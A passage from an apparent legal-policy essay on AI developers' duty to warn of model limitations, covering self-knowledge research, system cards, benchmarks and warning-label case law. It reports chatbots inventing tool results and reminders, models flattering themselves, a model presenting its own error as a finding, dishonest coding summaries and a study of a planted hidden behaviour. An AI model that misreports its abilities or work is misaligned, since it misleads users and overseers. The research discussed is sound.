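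Part of even this small correlation arises because a strong model that usually answers yes will tend to beat a weak model that usually answers no, even though neither has judged any particular question well. When the researchers compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except the second maths set.

That exception arose because, when asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often worked through it and then reported how the attempt had gone. The correlation was concentrated in pairs with one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median was 0.129, and was not significant when both models were of the same type. Moran and Whiting discount this result because they wanted to measure self-knowledge without the model attempting the problem. A parent would not care whether the model had attempted the problem if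 its warning was reliable. But working through a problem is more likely to expose an error in arithmetic than a false memory, because a model that misremembers the standard dose of a drug may misremember it again when it checks.

As a group, the models were also worst at predicting which questions they could answer where a warning would be most useful, on questions that some models got right and others got wrong. On general knowledge, the correlation between the group's predictions and its results was 0.59 across all questions. It fell to 0.23 on the questions that divided the models, and on most of the other benchmarks it was close to zero. Much of the apparent self-knowledge therefore came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong.

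A second opinion from another company's model may add less protection than it seems to. Before starting work, the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but that prediction was right on only 13% of those tasks.

The main weakness of Moran and Whiting's test is that it allowed only yes-or-no answers. A model that would have reported 95% confidence on one question and 60% on another may have answered yes for both, so the test could have missed some of the model's ability to predict its own failures. Still, a developer that wants to flag individual answers should not assume that a model's estimate of how hard a question is in general will show where that model is likely to fail.

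### Training a model to judge itself

Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies on both sides and notes that the field has no agreed definition of metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as metacognition. Most of the tests above also used models as their developers had released them, and a developer under a legal duty could train a model to predict its own failures better.

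In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models, four from the Qwen3 family and two from OLMo2, to decide before answering a question whether to attempt it or hand it to a stronger system. Each model first attempted every training question five times to establish which ones it could answer. The researchers then rewarded it when its choice matched that record.

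The researchers scored the models' choices about whether to attempt each problem on a scale where 1 is perfect and a model that attempts everything scores below 0.5. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 0.51 to 0.80 on maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science. Models trained by reward kept essentially all of their problem-solving ability. Models trained with a cruder method, copying the correct choice, kept on average only about a third of their maths ability. A law that pushed developers to add self-assessment could make a chatbot worse at solving problems if they did it badly.

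Much of the improvement carried over to new subjects. Two Qwen3 models trained on science scored 0.79 and 0.78 on maths, almost as well as if they had trained on maths. Transfer from maths to science was weaker, at 0.63 and 0.51. On 722 programming problems, which neither model had trained on, the best scores were 0.64 and 0.63, up from 0.36 and 0.41 without training. A computer can mark the answers in all these subjects. Advice about a headache is much further from what was tested, since the chatbot may be wrong because the patient left out a symptom.

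Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned only which questions are hard in general. They compared each model's choices on the programming problems with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE. When they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the choices still correlated with the model's own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. When they instead controlled for the model's own success rate, the correlation with OLMoE's was below 0.1. This is the best evidence here that training can give a model some knowledge of its own limits. But one other model is a rough guide to general difficulty, so part of the result may reflect what is hard for similar models.

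The researchers' definition of ability would be far too lenient for medicine. They counted the model as able to solve a maths question if it got at least one of five attempts right. A chatbot that gives the right dose one time in five should refer the question to someone else. A developer could set a stricter standard, but would have to show that the model's self-assessment still worked under it.

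A model that recognises its limits can pass difficult questions to a stronger model instead of warning the user. When the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters passed the maths questions it was unsure of to a much larger model, overall accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. Passing on the same number of questions at random gave 72%, and sending everything to the larger model gave 86%. Critics of warnings would prefer this use of self-assessment, because the user gets a better answer without having to notice or understand a warning.

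### Signals other than stated confidence

Developers can also look for signs of failure in self-ratings other than confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on several scales, including confidence, effort and ability. The models were GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and nine open models. Effort and ability generally predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best scale for each model instead of confidence raised discrimination by about 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Because the best scale was picked after seeing the results, that gain is overstated, and a developer should expect somewhat less. Effort worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence more often did best on recalling facts, which is closer to looking up a dose.

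GPT's and Claude's ratings of their own ability both reached a discrimination score of 0.89 on a subset of the tasks. A flag that good at marking likely errors could be valuable. If it marked 90% of wrong doses and 10% of right ones, then in a set of 800 doses with 100 errors, it would mark 160 doses and miss ten errors. If a better model got one dose in a thousand wrong, parents who phoned a pharmacist about every flagged dose would make about 112 calls for each error caught, compared with about a thousand if they phoned about every dose. But a score from a mixture of tasks partly reflects a model's ability to tell easy subjects from hard ones, so discrimination would probably be lower within a single subject such as children's doses.

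Bhattacharyya and colleagues also let the models decline hard questions before attempting them. Claude got 28% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it got 32% of the questions it attempted right, and 42% when it first considered its confidence, effort and ability. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 52% to 53%, even though its ratings helped predict which questions it would fail. A developer could make better use of such ratings by setting a cut-off for declining instead of leaving the decision to the model.

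Another option is to compare several answers to the same question. In Yang and colleagues' maths tests, agreement among five answers from a model without special training scored 0.78, almost as high as the 0.80 with that training. Methods that used only the question and needed no training scored at most 0.57. But the system has to write five answers to every question, and it will miss an error that it makes all five times.

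Signs of doubt can also appear in a model's written reasoning without affecting its conclusion. Moran and Whiting built a simple program to predict errors from features of the reasoning, such as its length and words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On three of the six benchmarks, the program predicted errors better than the model's own yes-or-no judgments did, even when 20 of those judgments were averaged.

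Likely errors can be detected before a model writes anything. *No Answer Needed* recorded the numbers that open models compute internally while processing trivia questions, and trained a simple predictor on them to identify questions the model would get wrong. The predictor also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, and it predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did. A hospital that rents access to a closed model cannot see these numbers, but the developer can. If the method works on leading models, this difference in access is a reason to place the duty to build such a predictor on the developer.

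### Guessing instead of declining

Recognising a doubtful question helps only if the system then declines to answer or warns that its answer may be wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead, using a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong. Rates differ widely between models, which suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable.

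A low hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that a model's answers are more reliable. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, guesses wrongly on six and declines four. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it guessed on six of the ten questions it did not get right, but only 6% of the answers it gives are wrong. Another model gets 30 right, guesses wrongly on seven and declines 63. Its hallucination rate is 10%, but 19% of its answers are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A parent deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer about a dose needs to know what share of its answers are wrong, and the hallucination rate alone does not measure that.

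## Whether a system's statements about itself could carry the duty

According to Scott Winters's complaint, he doubted ChatGPT's medical advice and asked it whether it was certain. Other people are likely to do the same, because typing a question is easier than finding a system card. A parent might ask a chatbot whether it is any good at children's doses. If such replies were reliable, the law could require developers to build chatbots that accurately describe their limits to anyone who asks. Unlike a printed notice, a reply could address the parent's exact question.

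To tell the parent how often its doses are wrong, the chatbot would need accurate information about its behaviour across thousands of conversations, not just a confidence figure for a single answer.

### Three proposals to bind what a system says

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard for everything an AI system states, including statements about itself. In their terms, an honest system states only what it believes, and a truthful system states only what is true. They would enforce truthfulness because nobody can reliably tell what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything. Enforcing honesty could also backfire. A developer might train a chatbot to believe that the doses it recommends are always right, and the chatbot could then honestly repeat this falsehood.

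No system can avoid every error, so the standard forbids only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The reason for the falsehood does not matter. Responsibility falls on the developer or on the "principal" who instructed the system, depending on whose failure caused the falsehood. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would judge statements that people reported afterwards. Either industry or government could run the scheme.

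The standard would do little for a parent who asks no questions, because it would almost never require a system to volunteer information. Evans and colleagues would like systems to be "open about the limits of their knowledge", but they leave this out of the standard because it is hard to specify. They expect users to fill the gap by asking follow-up questions, such as whether an independent auditor would find the conversation misleading. Winters tried something similar. The method depends on reliable answers, and Evans and colleagues concede that a system's statements about itself often cannot be checked without tools for reading its internal workings.

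In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry less about obvious fabrications than about subtle errors, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone. They call this "careless speech" and think it could gradually damage science, education and public debate, even if no single answer does measurable harm. They found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and most of those apply only to particular sectors, professions or state institutions.

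Wachter and colleagues would therefore create a duty for companies that provide general-purpose models, or commercial products based on them, to minimise careless speech and align their models with reliable knowledge. For enforcement, they look to product and platform law, and find the most promising precedent in a German decision that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They have little faith in disclaimers. On its help page for Gemini, Google warned that the chatbot could be wrong, recommended a feature for double-checking its answers, and added that this feature could be wrong too.

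In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose placing legal duties on AI systems themselves. They are concerned with future agents that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer, including committing crimes and torts, and they worry most about agents that work for governments. The law would give these agents duties about as broad as a person's and require that they be designed to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, under which a human agent must still obey the law while acting for someone else. Developers, deployers and users could still be liable for what an agent did.

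| Proposal | Who owes the duty | What breaches it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | The developer, or whoever instructs the system | A statement too likely to be false, if AI of the time could have recognised this | Certification and adjudication bodies, under industry or government rules |
| Wachter and colleagues | Companies that provide general-purpose models or products based on them | Failing to minimise careless speech | Courts and regulators, through product and platform law |
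| O'Keefe and colleagues | The AI agent, with a separate requirement that its design make it obey | An illegal act by the agent, or a design that permits one | The state, before and after the agent goes into use |

The law-following proposal contributes least to disclosure. An agent that obeys the law will describe its limits only if another law requires it. It would also refuse to commit fraud, but fraud usually depends on what the speaker knew or intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. A chatbot that wrongly says it is careful with medication doses may have no intent that a court could recognise.

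All three proposals could give a company a reason to make its chatbot's self-descriptions accurate. Whether the company could succeed is a technical question.

### How well models predict their own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (September 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and compared the predictions with measurements. The nine evaluations included tests of whether a model treats people differently by age or race, lies under pressure, breaks an airline's rules when a customer insists, or answers exam questions correctly. They tested twelve model configurations from six developers: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three run with and without reasoning.

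Their test of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user, shows how the scoring worked. A model answered exam questions in several subjects, a user then insisted on a different answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer. The score was the correlation between the model's predictions and its behaviour. Suppose a model gave in 40% of the time in philosophy, 20% in chemistry and 5% in algebra. With good self-knowledge, it would predict the highest rate for philosophy and the lowest for algebra, and score close to 1. It would score about 0 if its predictions were unrelated to its behaviour. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject also scored 0, because its prediction did not show where the problem was. Llama 3.3 did this in the real test, predicting that it would never give in.

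The table gives the average correlations across the evaluations.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model predicts its own behaviour from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model predicts the behaviour of AI agents in general from that description | 0.16 |
| The model predicts its own behaviour after seeing its results on other parts of the evaluation | 0.19 |
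| A different model makes the prediction from those results | 0.28 |
| The model predicts its own behaviour after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model predicts the behaviour of AI agents in general after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, with no questions to the model itself | 0.53 |

The first row is closest to the situation of a parent asking a chatbot about its habits, and there the models' predictions were almost useless. Showing the models the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about equally well, at 0.28. Asking a model about itself therefore brought no detectable benefit. The difference is small enough to be chance, so it does not show that the general question is better.

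Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that it makes more mistakes with rare disorders than with fever medicines. That may be true, but it is probably true of every chatbot, and a model could have learned it from reading about AI. A researcher who only compared the statement with the chatbot's test results would conclude that the chatbot knows its own limitations. Asking the control question would reveal the mistake, because the chatbot would say the same about AI systems in general.

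Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour, and the predictions matched the model's own behaviour only slightly better than they matched the other models' behaviour, at 0.27 against 0.25. Claude Sonnet 4, given another model's past results, predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same results. The useful information was in the record of results, which a developer can read without asking the model anything.

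The accuracy test comes closest to asking a model about its limitations. From a general description, models could hardly predict which exam subjects they would do badly in, with a correlation of 0.06. The average accuracy of the other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. A developer that had never tested its model would learn far more about its weak subjects from competitors' test results than from asking the model.

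That comparison is a little unfair because the models mostly struggled with the same subjects, so each had little individual weakness to report. The airline tests gave them more individual differences to report, since the models varied much more in when they broke the rules or passed a customer to a human. Even when shown the opening of each task, the models scored only 0.11 and 0.22 at predicting their own behaviour. Some of that failure may be because a long conversation is hard to predict from its start.

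The results are consistent with a small amount of self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, predictions made with the exact questions still added a little information, mostly on discrimination and sycophancy. The three larger models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a slight improvement. Most of the evaluations measured conduct instead of competence, so they are indirect evidence about doses. The results do fit Moran and Whiting's finding that models' predictions about individual questions mostly reflect the questions' general difficulty.

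### Flattering answers

Models consistently gave more favourable answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On the accuracy test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the analyses they had planned. But the models also predicted less harmful behaviour than the researchers measured. In a test of whether models would misuse tools under pressure, their predictions were too low by an average of 42 percentage points.

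A consistent bias is worse for a disclosure duty than random error. If a chatbot overstated its faults as often as it understated them, some parents would be needlessly alarmed and others falsely reassured. A bias toward understating faults mostly gives false reassurance, and it makes the developer's product look better than it is.

### Claims to abilities the system lacks

Some facts about a chatbot are much simpler than its error rate. For example, the company that set it up knows whether it can open a web page. Chatbots have made false statements about these facts too.

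*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a public chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot could only exchange text, so it could not browse the web, run programs or remember earlier conversations. Among 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python, the researchers identified 450 in which a user seemed to assume an ability that the chatbot lacked. In nearly half of those, the assumed ability involved internet access.

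The chatbot explicitly stated a limitation in only 31% of these conversations. The true share is somewhat higher, because the researchers searched for set phrases and missed milder corrections. But in other conversations the chatbot pretended to comply. It described web pages it had not opened and made up output for programs it had not run. When one user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, the chatbot replied that it had set one for 2 p.m., although it could not set reminders.

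Some users asked the chatbot directly whether it could run code or make pictures. Its answers were unreliable, because O'Brien and colleagues saw it claim abilities it lacked. True denials did not always help either. When the chatbot declined to decode a message, the user insisted that it could, and the chatbot then claimed to be able to "run a simulation of the code".

Users may learn more about a chatbot's limits when it visibly fails than when it pretends to succeed. When users wanted pictures, sounds or other output that is hard to fake in text, the chatbot admitted it could not provide it in 63% of conversations, and no user in the sample asked again in a second conversation. When users wanted internet access, the chatbot admitted it had none in only 25% of conversations, and 18% of users tried again in another one. Some of the people who could not get a picture may have stopped using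 the chatbot, so the comparison does not prove that they had learned its limits.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are poor guides to how often current models claim abilities they lack. Many chatbots can now browse the web and run code, which creates a new source of confusion because one company may give a model web access while another does not. The model cannot determine from its training which product it is in. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want companies to describe these features outside the conversation, for example with icons, and to show which commonly expected features are missing.

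### Training a model to describe itself

A developer under a legal duty could train its model to describe itself more accurately. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. All four became much better at predicting the tendency they were trained on, but the training also changed that tendency, about five times as much in Llama as in Gemma. A model trained this way may partly describe how it behaved before the training, so its developer has to measure its behaviour again. The improvement also did not extend consistently to other subjects, such as exam accuracy.

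They also trained models to predict features of their own reply to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of its general habits hardly improved (the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19). Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model's computations on a prompt contain information about the coming reply, but that no single computation contains a rate across many situations. A parent who asks how often a chatbot gets doses wrong is asking for such a rate.

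Other researchers have had more success with descriptions of what happens inside a model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the small model Llama 3.1 to describe which kinds of text activate particular features inside the original. Its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions. After the same kind of training, Qwen3, a model of similar size from another company, scored 70, and a Llama model almost nine times larger reached 74 at best. Two close relatives of Llama 3.1 scored 77, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal workings, which is a weaker condition than self-knowledge.

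Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an answer would change if part of the question were removed. A hospital could use a reliable version of this to check whether a suggested dose depended on the child's weight, but not to find out how often the doses were wrong.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tried to make models report habits that they normally leave out. One model, trained on fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, went on to give dangerous advice about other subjects connected with the sea, but did not mention this when asked about itself. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on its training data with its activity on ordinary text, then trained a small add-on that kept the difference active while the model described itself. With the add-on, the model mentioned "adding a dash of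 danger to my replies".

The researchers tested the method on seven planted behaviours and on one model with nothing hidden, asking each model 100 questions and collecting five replies to each. On average, at least one of the five replies was correct for 66% of the questions, compared with 39% for an earlier method. But 29% of all replies described a wrong behaviour. An auditor can test each reply as a lead, but a parent who gets one reply cannot tell whether it is wrong. The method also needs the training data and access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but a user of a closed chatbot does not.

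Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should make consistency between a model's self-descriptions and its behaviour a general aim of training. A developer can achieve this by changing either the self-descriptions or the behaviour. Suppose a chatbot claims that it always asks for a child's weight before giving a dose, but does so only half the time. Training it to admit this would make its self-description accurate, but training it to ask every time would do more for the child. Either change would satisfy a legal rule that required only accurate self-description.

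### Liability for a false self-description

An AI system's statement about itself is weak evidence of a limitation. A court would have little reason to believe ChatGPT's claim to be careful with symptoms if OpenAI offered it as evidence. If Winters produced a conversation in which ChatGPT said it missed emergencies, that would not show that OpenAI had measured the problem. Such statements could still harm a user who relied on them, and a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt*.

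A strict rule would make the company pay for harm caused by any false statement its chatbot made about itself, however careful the company had been. The standard that Evans and colleagues propose is more lenient, because it depends on whether AI of the time could have recognised the statement as likely to be false. Developers could then cite research like Blandfort and Pawar's to argue that no model could have recognised the error if no current model can describe its own habits accurately. Evans and colleagues partly answer this by treating an overconfident claim as negligent when nobody can settle the question. A chatbot that called itself reliable with doses, without test results to support the claim, could still break that rule.

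Strict liability works best for facts that the company controls, such as whether the chatbot can set a reminder, open a web page or pass a conversation to a human. The transcript would prove what the chatbot said, and the company's records would prove whether it was true. A company could avoid many false statements about such facts by having ordinary software check that an action has happened before the chatbot reports it. The Shamblins allege that ChatGPT made a false statement of this kind when it announced a handover to a human that it could not make.

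The rule works badly for statements about a system's habits and error rates. "I'm usually reliable with children's doses" has no exact meaning, so a court would first have to decide what error rate makes it false. A developer worried about liability could also train its chatbot to answer every question about itself with "I may be wrong", which is always true but gives a parent no useful information.

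### Directing users to tested results

Another rule would require the chatbot, when asked how good it was at a task, to give the developer's test result for that task and show where to read more. It could not improvise its own assessment. If the parent asked how accurate it was on children's doses, it would report that it got one in eight wrong. If the developer had not tested it on rare metabolic disorders, it would have to say so.

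This rule does not depend on self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system could describe itself accurately by looking up a record of its own behaviour, and in their experiments a different model could use such a record at least as well as the system itself. The chatbot could still misquote the record, just as the programming chatbot invented the contents of web pages. A developer could reduce that danger by having ordinary software insert the tested figure instead of having the model write it.

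A breach would also be easier to prove. A regulator could send a chatbot a thousand questions about its abilities, in the varied wording real users choose, and count how often it made up an answer. Nobody would have to decide what the chatbot believed or intended, or wait for someone to get hurt.

A link alone would achieve little, since a worried parent is unlikely to leave the conversation to read a technical report. The figure would have to appear in the reply. Even then, it would describe a type of question and not the particular answer on the screen, which Winters doubted. The rule also would not help a parent who never asks, so it could not replace a notice beside the dose.

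The law could use both rules, because they suit different statements. The developer would have to disclose the test results, since it is best placed to produce them. Whoever set up the product would be liable for false statements about its features. If a start-up left web access out of its app for parents and the chatbot still claimed to have checked the latest dosing guidance online, the start-up would have to pay for the resulting harm.

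## What an adequate statement of a model's limits would say

If a chatbot has to repeat its developer's test results, its statements can be only as good as the tests. Developers already publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. But a hospital or a patient wants to know how often the model will get their own questions wrong, and a benchmark score can be a poor guide to that.

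### Benchmark scores and real work

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI gave the same model and five others 11 tasks from its own office work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

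A percentage in a statement of limits is of little use to a deployer unless the developer also explains what it measures. The 65% figure means that the models' work met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. A reader might instead expect good work about two times in three, when Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements.

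Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance at work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, developers sometimes train models for them, and many are designed to compare new models with older ones rather than with people. Office work also produces failures that would not appear in a list of wrong answers. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

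Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November 2026 with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, but Fable averaged 82% on the office tasks and Astra averaged 65%. A business choosing between them on the index alone would miss that difference.

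Models rank differently on another test of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, although it was bad at software engineering. A software company that relied on the overall ranking would pick a model that is weak at the work the company needs.

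A developer cannot test its model on every customer's work, and Epoch AI needed its own staff to judge what counted as a good chart. But some failures are much easier to measure. For example, a company that hosts a chatbot can sample the questions people ask about combining medicines and have pharmacists mark the answers against a standard reference.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest models' weaknesses are getting harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. This makes it hard to write a statement about research or design work, where a developer may do better to publish an example than a number. A deployer who reads about the pilot experiment will know to check whether a surprising result comes from the model's own mistake. A missed drug interaction doesn't need such an example, because a pharmacist can tell whether the answer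 was wrong.

### How quickly a stated limit goes out of date

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance project as well as a paid professional. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, which came from 358 freelancers and are worth about $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's.

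| Date | Best agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure also appears in Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, and the November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In October 2025 a regulator could have required the accurate notice "AI agents fail at least 39 of every 40 freelance projects". Thirteen months later the best model failed fewer than 24 of every 40, so the old notice would have put people off useful help.

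The old figure was still true of the version of Manus that the researchers had tested. Differences between models on sale at the same time were also large. In July, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects and Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%. In Anthropic's November results, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed about 21%, compared with 41.3% for Fable 5.2. So a stated limit should include the model and version, the date of the test and any setting that affects the result. Anthropic obtained the 41.3% at high effort, a setting that lets the model do more work on each task, and a customer who chooses a cheaper setting should not assume the same rate.

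Higher scores can make warnings more important, because a client who has received two excellent designs may not check the third. Tech Brew (2025) reported that agents that year handed in corrupt or empty files, skipped parts of their instructions or produced shoddy work. A client doesn't need a warning to notice that a file won't open. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the latest result as proof that the model can do work that was previously impossible, but Fable 5.2 still falls short on nearly three projects in five.

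Repeating the important tests on each new version would keep the figures current and help a developer meet any duty to warn after release. Until the developer repeats a test, the notice should give the version last tested and the date of that test, and state that the developer has not yet run it on the new version.

### What a system card discloses

System cards are the obvious place to look for such figures. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card is 319 pages long, and page 155 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

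This limitation is useful for a software company to know. In Anthropic's test, about one summary in 22 misrepresented the work, so a manager should not approve a change based on the model's summary alone. The rate may be higher or lower on ordinary projects, because their conditions may differ from the test's. A manager is also unlikely to find this information on page 155, just as doctors were unlikely to read Sterling's product card.

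Cards often sort failures in ways that suit researchers. The honesty section of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate tests for invented facts, invented facts in other languages, false premises in a question, and invented claims about the user's own input. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that section, reports that the model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure. That helps a researcher following Anthropic's progress, but a patient asking about two medicines needs to know how often the model gets such questions wrong. A model can improve on every earlier version and still be too unreliable for questions about medicines.

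The opening of a card can also give readers a one-sided picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, begins with the model's advances in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. It then describes safeguards that stop the model from performing some dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The first page would be more useful to deployers if it also listed the common tasks the model does badly, with a link from each to its full test.

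Developers can correct cards more quickly than printed labels. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic fixed figures labeled with the wrong model's name and changed which setting the card listed as the model's best on one test. A hospital relying on a card should therefore record which version it read. The developer should also notify customers directly when a correction changes a figure they may be using, since few will reread 319 pages to find it.

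Despite these faults, a model card is a good source for shorter warnings. A software company can use the card's summary rate to write an instruction for its engineers. A patient using a consumer chatbot has nobody to write one for them, so the developer has to write the short warning, and a court may later have to decide whether it was good enough.

### How courts judge a warning

A warning can be true and still be legally inadequate. The *Restatement (Third)* requires a "reasonable" warning, but its commentary notes that courts have no easy guideline for recognising one. FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels* explains that a warning need not be the best possible one, only what a reasonably careful manufacturer would provide. Juries usually decide whether a warning was adequate, and FindLaw tells manufacturers that jurors often conclude it wasn't because someone got hurt.

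Two courts have given more specific tests. In *Pittman v. Upjohn* (1994), a man had taken his grandmother's diabetes drug by mistake. Tennessee's highest court listed five considerations:

- The warning must adequately indicate the scope of the danger.
- It must convey how serious the harm could be.
- Its physical form must be enough to alert a reasonably careful person.
- An instruction may be inadequate if it omits what could happen to someone who ignores it.
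- The company must use an adequate means of delivering the warning.

The drug maker won, because it had adequately warned the doctors who prescribed the drug.

In *Martin v. Hacker* (1993), a case about a man who killed himself while taking a drug for high blood pressure, New York's highest court asked whether the drug's warning was accurate, clear and consistent, and whether it conveyed the risk forcefully enough. To be accurate, a warning had to be correct, complete and up to date about known side effects. Clarity required direct language, and consistency meant that no passage contradicted or weakened what another had stated. The court read the drug's package insert as a whole and held that it clearly warned doctors of depression severe enough to lead to suicide.

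Both courts were judging warnings meant for doctors, so a notice for patients would need plainer words. The consistency test is also harder to meet for a chatbot than for a drug, because the chatbot's answer appears on the same screen as the warning. If the answer is "these drugs do not interact" and the notice below it is "this chatbot can make mistakes", the patient reads a confident, specific statement and a vague one that weakly contradicts it. A package insert written like that would do badly under *Martin*. The developer could argue that the answer is not part of the warning, but the patient has to decide what to do after reading both.

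### Making the claimant write the warning

These tests help a jury find fault with an existing warning, but they do not require anyone to produce a better one. Twerski and Henderson's *Fixing Failure to Warn* (2015) details their proposal that claimants specify a reasonable alternative warning. They had called warning law an "empty shell" in 1990, but left this rule out of the *Restatement (Third)*. This was partly because courts were not asking for it, and partly because many products carried no warning, so "alternative" seemed an odd word for the one the claimant wanted.

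Their best example of a claim that lacked such a warning is *Moran v. Faberge* (1975). A teenager poured cologne over a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court restored a verdict for the friend because the maker had not warned that the cologne was flammable, although nobody had proposed wording for a warning. The vapour caught fire only within a quarter of an inch of a flame, and the product had been free of accidents for 27 years. Large red letters reading "FLAMMABLE" would have exaggerated the danger, while an accurate sentence in small type might have gone unread. A warning against smoking while putting on cologne would have been easy to follow but would not have covered candles.

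In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1999), a 17-year-old lost his hand and forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder after someone there had removed its guard. A federal appeals court held that the maker should have warned workers that they did not have to accept the risk of an unguarded grinder. The teenager read very little English, but the court did not consider whether the warning needed to be in several languages or in pictures. In a later case, a jury awarded more than $48 million to a man paralysed by the hood of a baggage tractor. Nobody had settled whether the warning belonged on the tractor or in a manual he might never have opened.

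Twerski and Henderson would require claimants to specify the text, location and size of the warning they wanted, and whether it would use words or pictures. Claimants could wait until discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other. If they still had no specific warning to propose, the judge could dismiss the claim. Courts could keep presuming that people heed warnings, but the company would have a fair chance of rebutting the presumption because it would know what warning the claimant was proposing.

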